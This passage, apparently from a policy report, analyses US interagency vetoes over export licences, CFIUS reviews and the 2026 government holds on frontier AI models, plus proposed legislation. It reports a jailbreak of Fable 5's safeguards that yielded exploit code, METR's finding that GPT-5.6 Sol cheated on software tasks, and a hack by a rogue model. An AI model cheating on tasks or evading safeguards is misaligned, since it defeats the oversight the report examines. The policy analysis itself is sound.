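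Objecting takes more effort at each stage. An appeal from the Operating Committee needs the signature of a Senate-confirmed official, and any later appeal needs a letter from the head of the department. Like majority with veto, these requirements separate mild doubts from serious ones, but an appeal only leads to another hearing.

Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, estimates in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* (2021) that about 1% of applications traditionally reached the committee and that 5% to 10% of its decisions went to the next level. At those rates, the roughly 30,500 applications Commerce processed in 2025 would have produced about 300 disputes and 15 to 30 appeals. The true figures may be higher, because Kim says new rules on the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC brought many more cases.

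Kim reports that in most disputes the chair's decision matched a unanimous recommendation from the departments. This suggests that discussion resolved many of the disputes, as it did in Goeree and Yariv's laboratory groups, although the account comes from Kim, who made the decisions.

The chair has more power than the table suggests. Four departments vote on an appeal, and if they split two against two, the chair's decision stands. If the chair approves a sale and Commerce supports it, Defense needs both State and Energy to overturn the approval. If the chair refuses the sale, those who want it approved need three votes. Under the order, the Secretary of Commerce chooses the chair, though Kim says the chair is meant to be neutral.

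Members of Congress have tried to change this. Kim describes a failed 2021 amendment that would have let any one agency dominate the process. A 2023 House report proposed majority voting in the Operating Committee, especially on exports to China, according to *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*. The committee already votes on satellites, some jet engine technology and certain emerging technologies. Majority voting would not help a department that stands alone, but a majority overruled by the chair, which can already win on appeal, would no longer need to appeal.

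### When the lead agency is the slow one

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues the licences, took 38 days on average to process an application in fiscal 2023. It processed 37,943 that year and denied 2% of them, according to Marine Link. In 2025 it processed about a fifth fewer and took 62 days, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. The bureau notes that the 2025 figure is well under the 90-day limit and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work.

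The official average wait covers only finished applications. Companies surveyed for the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reported applications pending for one to two years. Only 30% thought the bureau largely kept to its procedures and timelines, compared with 47% for the other reviewing agencies. The council lobbies for companies that want licences. A CSIS survey also found much longer waits than the official average, but CSIS warns that its survey leans towards chip exporters.

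Under the order, the lead agency can become the bottleneck. If Defense misses its deadline, Commerce can go ahead as though Defense had consented. But if Commerce misses the 90-day limit, the order neither grants the licence nor gives the applicant a right to go to court, so the delay works as a refusal without reasons. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites reports that the bureau was holding routine applications indefinitely.

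Staffing is part of the problem. Applications rose 53% between 2013 and 2023, but the bureau's export administration office, which handles licensing, had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). Commerce has since lost about 20% of its staff, according to the Senate letter. Disagreement between departments also slows licensing. In January 2024 a senior bureau official said it was delaying chip licences because the other departments were still working through complex new rules (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving 'Many' Huawei Applications, Official Says* (2024)).

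GAO found that some of this disagreement came from poor access to information rather than concern about risk. The bureau keeps its files in several systems, and the reviewing departments could not easily see everything in them. Officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denial just to trigger the dispute process, where the bureau would have to share what it knew. A count of objections would therefore overstate how often departments thought a sale was dangerous.

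Defense also identified seven licences from which the bureau had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed. The bureau said that it had removed conditions from five of them, and that those conditions were redundant or did not apply. Defense had found out only by chance, while looking up precedents for new applications. An adviser that negotiates conditions needs to see the final licence, because the lead agency could otherwise remove them without the adviser knowing.

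### AI chips in 2025 and 2026

In June 2026 the government extended export controls to AI models, but it has controlled chip exports for longer. The administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD*). That December, President Trump agreed to sales of a stronger chip, the H200, with the government taking a 25% cut.

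Sellers still needed licences. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November 2026 that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, had pressed staff to process them faster. Two of its unnamed sources said Kessler had sometimes told staff to approve sales over other departments' objections (Stanciuc, 2026, in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

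The objecting departments could in principle have appealed, but the appeal would have gone first to a committee whose chair works under Kessler, then to a board chaired by the Commerce Secretary, and finally to the President, who had already agreed to the sales. An appeal can correct an official who misapplies a policy, but it does little for a department that opposes the policy itself.

Policy can also change results far more than procedure does. The bureau says that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, a list of foreign parties that face special restrictions. Spread evenly over four years, that is about 390 every nine months. In the last nine months of 2025 the bureau granted 16, under the same order. (Its officials wanted to look stricter than their predecessors, and companies may also have applied less often.)

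The public rarely sees individual licences, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of records on AI chips for China. The bureau approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had sought to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals came within six months (CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026)). They included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

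Defense added some of the buyers to that list only after they had received their licences. Like a new safety warning on an approved medicine, a later listing could be a sign of false approval. But Defense also reviews licence applications, so by listing a buyer it may just be repeating an objection that was already overruled.

Few of the chips seem to have arrived. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that exports of H200s had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Stanciuc reports that by November H200s were piling up in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding its own approvals. China's government in effect also had a veto, so it is too early to judge from the sales whether the American objectors were right.

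### CFIUS and the deals that never reach the President

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which some people want to copy for AI, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. The Treasury chairs it, and the other members are the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security and two White House offices. Members seek consensus. They can clear a deal, with or without conditions, but only the President can prohibit one. One objecting member can therefore delay a deal but needs the President's support to block it.

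The committee has 30 days to assess a short filing, called a declaration. A full notice gets a 45-day review, which can lead to a 45-day investigation and, in extraordinary circumstances, 15 more days. The President then has 15 days to decide. CFIUS reported 347 cases for 2025, including 140 declarations and 207 notices. It cleared 92 of the declarations outright. The table shows selected outcomes for the notices, and some notices appear under more than one heading.

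| Outcome of notices filed in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Went on to an investigation | 114 |
| Withdrawn and refiled | 51 |
| Abandoned over security concerns or the committee's terms | 7 |
| Abandoned for commercial reasons | 3 |
| Cleared with conditions | 15 |
| Prohibited by the President | 2 |

Presidents ruled on only nine of the 2,263 foreign investment notices filed between 2016 and 2025. As with the EPA's wetland veto, the small number of rulings is a poor measure of the power behind them. In 2025, more than three companies abandoned deals over security concerns for every company the President stopped.

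The official figures understate how long some companies wait. The median review closed in 45 days and the median investigation in 91, so the committee, like the DEA after its reform, tends to use nearly all the time it has. A company still negotiating when time runs short can withdraw and refile with the committee's permission. If it withdraws on day 90 and is cleared on day 90 of its second attempt, it has waited at least 180 days, but the statistics record two cases of 90 days each. The share of notices withdrawn and refiled rose from 18% in 2023 to 25% in 2025, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026). The figures also leave out government shutdowns, which paused the clocks on active cases for more than 120 days in total.

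In most refilings, the committee had warned that the deal posed a security risk, and the companies wanted more time to consider its terms. These can include limits on sharing technology, keeping facilities in the United States, or a security officer approved by the government. The members negotiate together, which should keep their demands from accumulating. By the end of 2025 the committee was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. The monitoring agencies made 40 site visits that year, about one for every six of these, although they also used audits and company reports.

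Once a company is cleared, neither the committee nor the President can reopen the case unless, for example, the company gave false information or broke its agreement. Ligado had no such protection. This gives companies a reason to file even when the law doesn't require it, but many still don't file. In 2025 the committee identified thousands of deals that might have needed review, looked into 90 and asked for filings on nine.

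Protection from reopening doesn't help a company whose deal the President has prohibited, but a new President may allow the deal. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of US Steel in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review and let the deal proceed that June under a security agreement. Outsiders can't tell whether the agreement removed a real danger or whether there was never one.

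### Deadlines for telecom licences

The security agencies that advise the FCC on foreign-owned telecom companies had no deadlines until 2020. China Mobile applied for a licence in 2011, the executive branch recommended refusal in 2018, and the FCC refused in 2019. In April 2020, President Trump's Executive Order 13913 turned an informal group known as Team Telecom into a committee of the Justice, Defense and Homeland Security departments, chaired by the Attorney General. The committee has 120 days for a first review and another 90 if it needs to look more closely.

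The committee only makes recommendations to the FCC, which decides but generally defers to the departments on security. The 120 days begin when the chair judges that the applicant has fully answered the committee's questions. This gives the reviewers some control over their own deadline, as states have with water certificates for pipelines.

### What the records leave out

Neither Commerce nor CFIUS publishes a measure of whether its decisions made the country safer. Commerce's export bureau told Congress that export controls "had a positive impact" on national security, citing enforcement figures such as $324 million in penalties in 2025. Those figures show only that it caught people breaking the rules. In its largest smuggling case, prosecutors accuse three people of sending $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. If the charges are true, a stricter voting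 rule for China licences would not have stopped them.

The bureau's checks on shipped goods could provide a better measure. In fiscal 2025 it made 1,786 of them to see whether buyers were using the goods as agreed, but its report gives no failure rate. Publishing separate rates for sales that every department supported and sales that one opposed would show whether objections predict failed checks. If the bureau checked contested sales no more often than others, however, Kim's estimate of 1% implies only about 18 checks on contested sales a year. To get a larger sample, it would have to check them more often or pool several years.

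Refusals are even harder to judge. House members have cited the bureau's low denial rate, under 2% in one six-month period, as a sign of leniency (Congressional Record (2024)). But in fiscal 2023 it approved only 85% of applications, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. With 2% denied, about 13% were neither approved nor denied, presumably because the bureau returned them without a decision. The bureau's 2025 report doesn't give the number of denials or of disputes that reached the Operating Committee.

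Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to fill these gaps. Kim says exporters learn the decision on their application but not the details behind it, so a company wrongly refused a licence can't easily show the mistake. CFIUS must keep even the existence of a filing confidential, with few exceptions, and it tells Congress about its recommendations to block deals only in a classified report. Much of this secrecy is justified, because explaining why a buyer is suspect could expose an intelligence source. Publishing totals would carry much less of that risk. Commerce could publish, without naming buyers, how many applications each department opposed, how many of those went ahead anyway, and how many applications passed because a department missed its 30-day deadline.

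## What happened when US agencies reviewed frontier models in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review for frontier AI models and disclaimed any licensing. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export powers to take two AI models off the market. Under the same powers, several departments can contest a licence to export an advanced chip, but Commerce did not have to ask them before acting on the models. By the end of June, OpenAI had limited the release of its next models at the government's request.

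### What the June order set up

In May the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should test AI models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Infighting over how strict and mandatory the programme should be then delayed the executive order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The final text of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work this way.

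| Task | Who decides | Who advises |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the review framework | Treasury, the NSA and CISA together | Commerce (through NIST) and White House offices |
| Deciding which models are "covered" | The director of the NSA | CISA, White House offices and other Defense officials |
| Choosing partners for early access | Developers, together with the government | Nobody named |
| Allowing a release | Nobody | Nobody |

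One lead agency chooses the covered models in consultation with others. The order gives Commerce no named role in that choice, although its testing centre, CAISI, had the most practice at examining models before release. Treasury, the NSA and CISA design the framework together, and the order has no procedure for settling disagreements among them.

A developer that takes part gives the government access to its model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The public release comes later, so the total delay can exceed 30 days. A developer can decline to take part, but the NSA's director may still use a classified benchmark to label its model as covered. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), notes that developers can't decline this label. The order attaches no penalty to it.

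A White House official later cited the order as barring any mandatory licence, but its wording is narrower. The section on AI models does not authorise a licence, and a later section leaves every department's existing legal powers unchanged, including Commerce's power over exports.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. In the preceding weeks, US government testers, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide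 range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic told the government several times when it would launch, and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The objection came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, which told officials on the evening of 11 June that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. By Anthropic's account, the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access at about 10 p.m.

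The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States or employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick when he realised what the letter meant, and Lutnick replied that taking the models offline was the goal. The law is unsettled on whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question, according to an essay for the Harvard Law Review.

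Lutnick acted at the President's direction, but no other department had to agree. Kessler, the head of Commerce's export bureau, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said such letters do not need sign-off from State, Defense and Energy. The earlier tests did not bind Commerce either. A company that CFIUS has cleared can usually rely on the decision, but Anthropic had no such decision, and the government's silence protected it for only three days.

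Restoring access to the models involved many more agencies. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already dealt with the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its changes insufficient and asked for more. Treasury and White House technology and cyber officials joined the talks, and agency heads then approved the fixes one after another, according to a US official cited by Axios. On 26 June Commerce exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but left Fable 5 restricted, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

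Commerce could stop the models alone, but several agencies had to be satisfied before the models could return. In practice, this made the restart look like a joint veto, although only Commerce had to withdraw its order. It is not publicly known whether Lutnick would have overruled an agency that held out. The process took 18 days, still much less time than the average export licence took in 2025.

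### A dispute over what counts as harm

Neither side seems to dispute that Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked the questions that ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis.

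Administration officials were looking at the capabilities behind the safeguards. One told Axios that they did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On that view, even a small breach that yields nothing new matters, because it is evidence that the safeguards may not keep Mythos's hacking skills from the public. The FCC and the Defense Department had a similar disagreement over Ligado's network. Tests can show how much extra help an attacker gets from a jailbreak, but they can't settle how worried regulators should be about a safeguard that failed once.

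The government says it did its own analysis. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler told Congress, and referred questions about the analysis to CAISI. But officials had less than a day between Amazon's warning and the letter, and they have not published any results. The public knows CAISI's opinion mainly through Anthropic, which reports that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. This is consistent with the official's account that CAISI turned down the first fixes, since a strong system may still have one known weakness. Outsiders have little evidence to check these accounts against. The June *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office mentions reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

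Anthropic's main fix was a better classifier, a small AI system that screens requests to the larger one. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company also made other promises, including earlier access to future models, dedicated staff for joint research and a share of its computing power for government testing. Some of this continues older cooperation, but a dispute over one jailbreak still ended with commitments about every later frontier model. An agency's power to block releases tends to grow in this way when the agency can also set conditions. In his letter, Lutnick reserves the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that the letter includes no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

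### GPT-5.6, held back by request

While Fable 5 was still offline, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, asked OpenAI to limit its next release, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Lutnick told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June that all the relevant parts of government should have tested and approved the model, according to a source cited by Axios. That requirement amounts to a joint veto, though no statute or order contains it.

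OpenAI complied on 26 June. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the limited preview as a short-term step taken at the government's request and said such a process should not become the default. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI gave the government the names of customers and the government gave feedback on them. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

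| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who acted | Commerce, at the President's direction | Two White House offices |
| Legal force | Export-control order | A request |
| Known government testers | CAISI and the NSA | CAISI |
| Time held back | 18 days, for nearly all users | 13 days, with access for approved partners |
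| Reason given | A security threat, with no details | Security concerns |

The 13-day figure understates the length of the review, because OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline on 12 June. That contact lasted at least 27 days.

When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported a "green light", a White House official replied, correctly as a matter of law, that "no such permission is required or granted". But the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* quotes Lutnick, who had written a week earlier that the government had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know the export bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they leave the voluntary path.

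OpenAI therefore resembled a developer who redesigns a project because a veto is likely. Two weeks of limited access harmed it much less than an export order would have, and the records will show no refusal. Altman said the company made "many changes" during the talks but named none of them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). The threat may not fully explain OpenAI's cooperation, because that cooperation began before anyone had seen the threat carried out.

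### The framework that nobody outside can read

In early August, officials finished the framework required by the June order and presented it to selected companies. They do not plan to publish it, and only participating companies will see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Outsiders know only what people who attended the meetings have disclosed.

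According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either phrase. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Reviewers therefore see something close to the final product, but by then the developer has settled its launch plans, and any objection will be harder to address.

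Various officials will conduct the review, so no single office is in charge. The reported terms include no rule on whether one official can hold up a release or what happens if the officials still disagree on day 30. If silence counts as consent, the developer can launch, but few developers would rely on that after June.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights (the numbers that make a model work) anyone can download, and places no restrictions on them after release. This is backwards in one respect, because a check before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. A developer could also avoid review by publishing its weights, though it would be giving away a model it hoped to sell.

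The administration's reason for the exclusion is that it wants American open models used around the world, as the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said in August, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). A US approval requirement would not stop Chinese developers from publishing their own. The NSA seems to be interested in more models than the framework covers. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that month that the agency wants access to "all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

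### A task force on top

In October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The June order names neither official in its section on model releases.

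*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If the 120 days began with the charter, they will end in mid-February 2027. Companies report incidents after a model is in use, so the task force's first demand concerns a different stage from the 30-day review. The task force adds two more senior officials who could ask a company to wait, but such a request would still rest on Commerce's legal authority.

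### The administration's case and its critics

The administration defended the June shutdown as urgent. Trump's adviser David Sacks said that Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Officials also feared that China would use the model or copy it by training on its answers. Fortune (2026) relayed senior officials' account that the export controls were a last resort after hours of talks. If the officials were right about the danger, the ordinary procedure for export disputes would have been far too slow.

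This argument has some merit. The earlier arithmetic showed that a lone alarm can justify a temporary hold even when most lone alarms are false, because a hold does much less harm than a permanent refusal. But urgency only justifies delaying the explanation, and none ever came. Anthropic itself published a general description of the technique 18 days later, so the need to keep the method secret can't be the whole reason for the silence.

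*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the White House now controls the release of powerful models without authority from Congress. Conner says an administration could use unpublished rules to favour one company over a rival, or to give one political party but not the other early access as a "trusted partner". These examples are hypothetical, though he points to the administration's separate fight with Anthropic over Pentagon contracts. In October, Conner wrote on the legal site Lawfare that outsiders don't know whether the framework lets companies share covered models with foreign governments.

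Conner doesn't oppose a power to stop a model, and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Conner proposes that Congress grant a temporary power, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Critics with different politics make a similar complaint. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Fortune that the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules. Anthropic also wants a statute that lets the government block unsafe releases.

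Much of the argument is therefore about procedure. Kessler expects more rules on frontier releases but told Congress that more regulation does not necessarily mean more security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that if review stays voluntary, a major developer might decline to take part, or 30 days might be too short to find the danger. After June, a refusal looks less likely, but only because of a power that the order doesn't mention.

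### Why these cases can't show a safety effect

Both companies released their models after the reviews, and at least one added a safeguard it had not planned, which is evidence that the reviews changed products. It is much harder to tell whether the reviews prevented any harm, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed online. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker blocked from using Fable 5 could have got the same help from an older model.

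There are also far too few releases to show whether reviews reduce harm. If 5% of frontier models were dangerous, as in the earlier example, two releases would both be harmless 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), even without reviews. If reviews halved the share of releases that cause serious harm, from 5% to 2.5%, researchers would need about 900 reviewed and 900 unreviewed releases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. The excluded open models could one day serve as an unreviewed group, but they would differ from the closed ones in capability and users.

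The holds may have made some people less safe. Organisations that defend computer systems had Mythos 5 and lost access to it for two weeks or more. OpenAI similarly complained that its limited preview kept its model from most cyber defenders. Neither company has measured the harm, and both had a commercial reason to stress it.

Some narrower questions can be answered. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so it could have counted how often anyone used Amazon's technique before the shutdown. CAISI could publish how the old and new safeguards performed on the same attacks without describing the attacks.

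Neither figure would cover dangers outside cybersecurity. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the most capable version of GPT-5.6, called Sol, cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested the same way, according to the Center for AI Safety. The June order directs agencies to benchmark hacking ability, but it doesn't make any of them responsible for deciding how a finding like METR's should affect a release.

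## Who could block a release under each proposed AI gate

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both reached the public in July 2026 after reviews that no statute had set up. Several members of Congress want to replace those reviews with a process set by law, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their own plans. Congress had passed none of these plans by early December. Most of them name one official who could stop a model, usually the Secretary of Commerce, so the question of how agencies should vote rarely comes up. Additional vetoes come mainly from outside the plans, through state law, export controls and foreign regulators.

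### The CFIUS option of 2024

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published the *Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks*. It covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks from the largest models. A developer would need a licence before releasing a model, and the licence would determine how widely the developer could share it. For example, a developer might be allowed to release the weights of a low-risk model openly but share a riskier one only with vetted customers.

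The senators offered four options for who would issue the licences: the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a committee of existing agencies modelled on CFIUS. Only the committee would make several agencies share the decision. That suits the four dangers, since the Energy Department knows about nuclear weapons, the NSA about cyberattacks and the health department about pathogens. In the earlier arithmetic, vetoes were easiest to justify when each agency could see a danger that the others would miss. But a faithful copy of CFIUS would not give its members vetoes, because CFIUS members can only delay a deal and only the President can prohibit one.

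A gate copied from CFIUS would also be slow. A CFIUS case that uses every stage takes 120 days, while Fable 5 was off the market for 18 days. CFIUS's limits on reopening a cleared deal make little sense for a model whose weaknesses are discovered in use, as Fable 5's were.

When Romney and his colleagues turned the framework into a bill that December, they put the reviewing office inside Commerce. The main bills of late 2026 do the same.

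### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let developers release a model without approval. Large developers would have to register, publish a safety framework and report on each new model. The government could intervene through emergency orders. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, produced the first version of the bill in July 2026.

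The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control. The Secretary must consult an Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary appoints, but doesn't need that official's concurrence, and no other department has a say in the decision.

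| Step | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | Commerce Secretary | Lapses after 45 days at most |
| Request for a hearing | The developer | 10 days after the order |
| Ruling after the hearing | Commerce Secretary | 30 days after the request |
| Final order | Commerce Secretary | Lasts 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Court challenge | Federal district court in Washington, D.C. | Court sets a schedule within 10 days |
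| Appeal | D.C. Circuit | Developer files within 30 days of the judgment |

A provisional order could block a model for 45 days without any judge reviewing the reasons. Except for constitutional claims, courts could not review the order until a final order had replaced it, and if the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, there would be no final order to challenge. The Secretary would have to send the provisional order to Congress within three days but would not have to publish it. The Fable 5 suspension would have begun and ended within the 45 days.

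Anthropic would still have been better off than it was in June. The Secretary would have had to give it notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. The order would have had to list the conditions for lifting it, and Anthropic could have demanded a hearing at which the Secretary had to show adequate evidence. But the Secretary would also have decided the outcome of that hearing, so the first independent review would have been in court. There, a judge would have deferred to the Secretary unless the final order was arbitrary or unlawful.

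It is less clear whether Commerce could have used this power against Fable 5. Anthropic argued that other companies' models could write the same exploit code. The House text counts help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", which seems to favour Anthropic. But the exception for public information applies only when people can find it somewhere other than an AI model, which seems to favour Commerce. Much the same dispute could have gone to court.

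The bill would also have limited the method Commerce used in June. No federal official, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure, and a developer could sue to stop any attempt to bypass it. But the export powers would presumably still be available if the Secretary gave a different reason, such as an objection to foreigners using the model or a security concern short of imminent catastrophe.

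An independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by Commerce, would do the routine checks. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor. The auditor would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. It could not block anything itself. The developer would have to respond to its recommendations, but would not have to follow them unless Commerce wrote rules requiring that. The auditor's role would therefore be much like that of an adviser to a lead agency.

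### Three stronger bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that sets up testing, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

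Obernolte has not joined Trahan's revision, which leaves out binding federal safety standards. Like the July version, it relies on private auditors for testing.

The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so it differs most from the FRONTIER Act when the regulator is slow. A model that nobody has reviewed can go on sale if the regulator has only an emergency power, but a licence requirement would make it wait, as new drugs once waited for the DEA, unless the law treats silence as consent after a deadline. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That seems right for GPT-5.6, but a licence would also replace an informal request with a decision that a developer could ordinarily challenge in court. In an August letter about the present system, Schiff and other senators had objected that the standards for judging a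 model's security risk were opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties: Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. They released an outline in November and, according to Targeted News Service, the draft text on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The testing centre, CAISI, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, which would let one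 agency prevent a model from being developed.

Embedded evaluators would gather their own evidence, so the Secretary would depend less on the developer's account than under the other two bills. But no second agency would be there to catch a mistake. In the earlier arithmetic, a majority of three independent agencies approved about half as many dangerous models as one agency did. Better evidence could close that gap only if the evaluators have the time and expertise to look for every kind of danger.

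Hashim and colleagues see timing as the draft's main weakness. The Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress had passed the draft on the day it came out, the testing would have begun in June 2028.

### A second emergency switch

A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). They introduced it on 23 July, one day after the date on the FRONTIER text. The bill followed a hack by a rogue OpenAI model, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

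The bill addresses whether a company can turn its model off, an ability the others largely take for granted. Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu point out that no law guarantees it. Companies would also have to report incidents and keep forensic records.

If Congress passed both July bills and both powers stood, either Secretary could veto keeping a model on the market. But under the FRONTIER bill, no other law may be read as giving power to stop a model over imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to FRONTIER's procedure. Without such a reference, courts would have to decide whether Homeland Security had any power left in the emergencies its bill was meant for.

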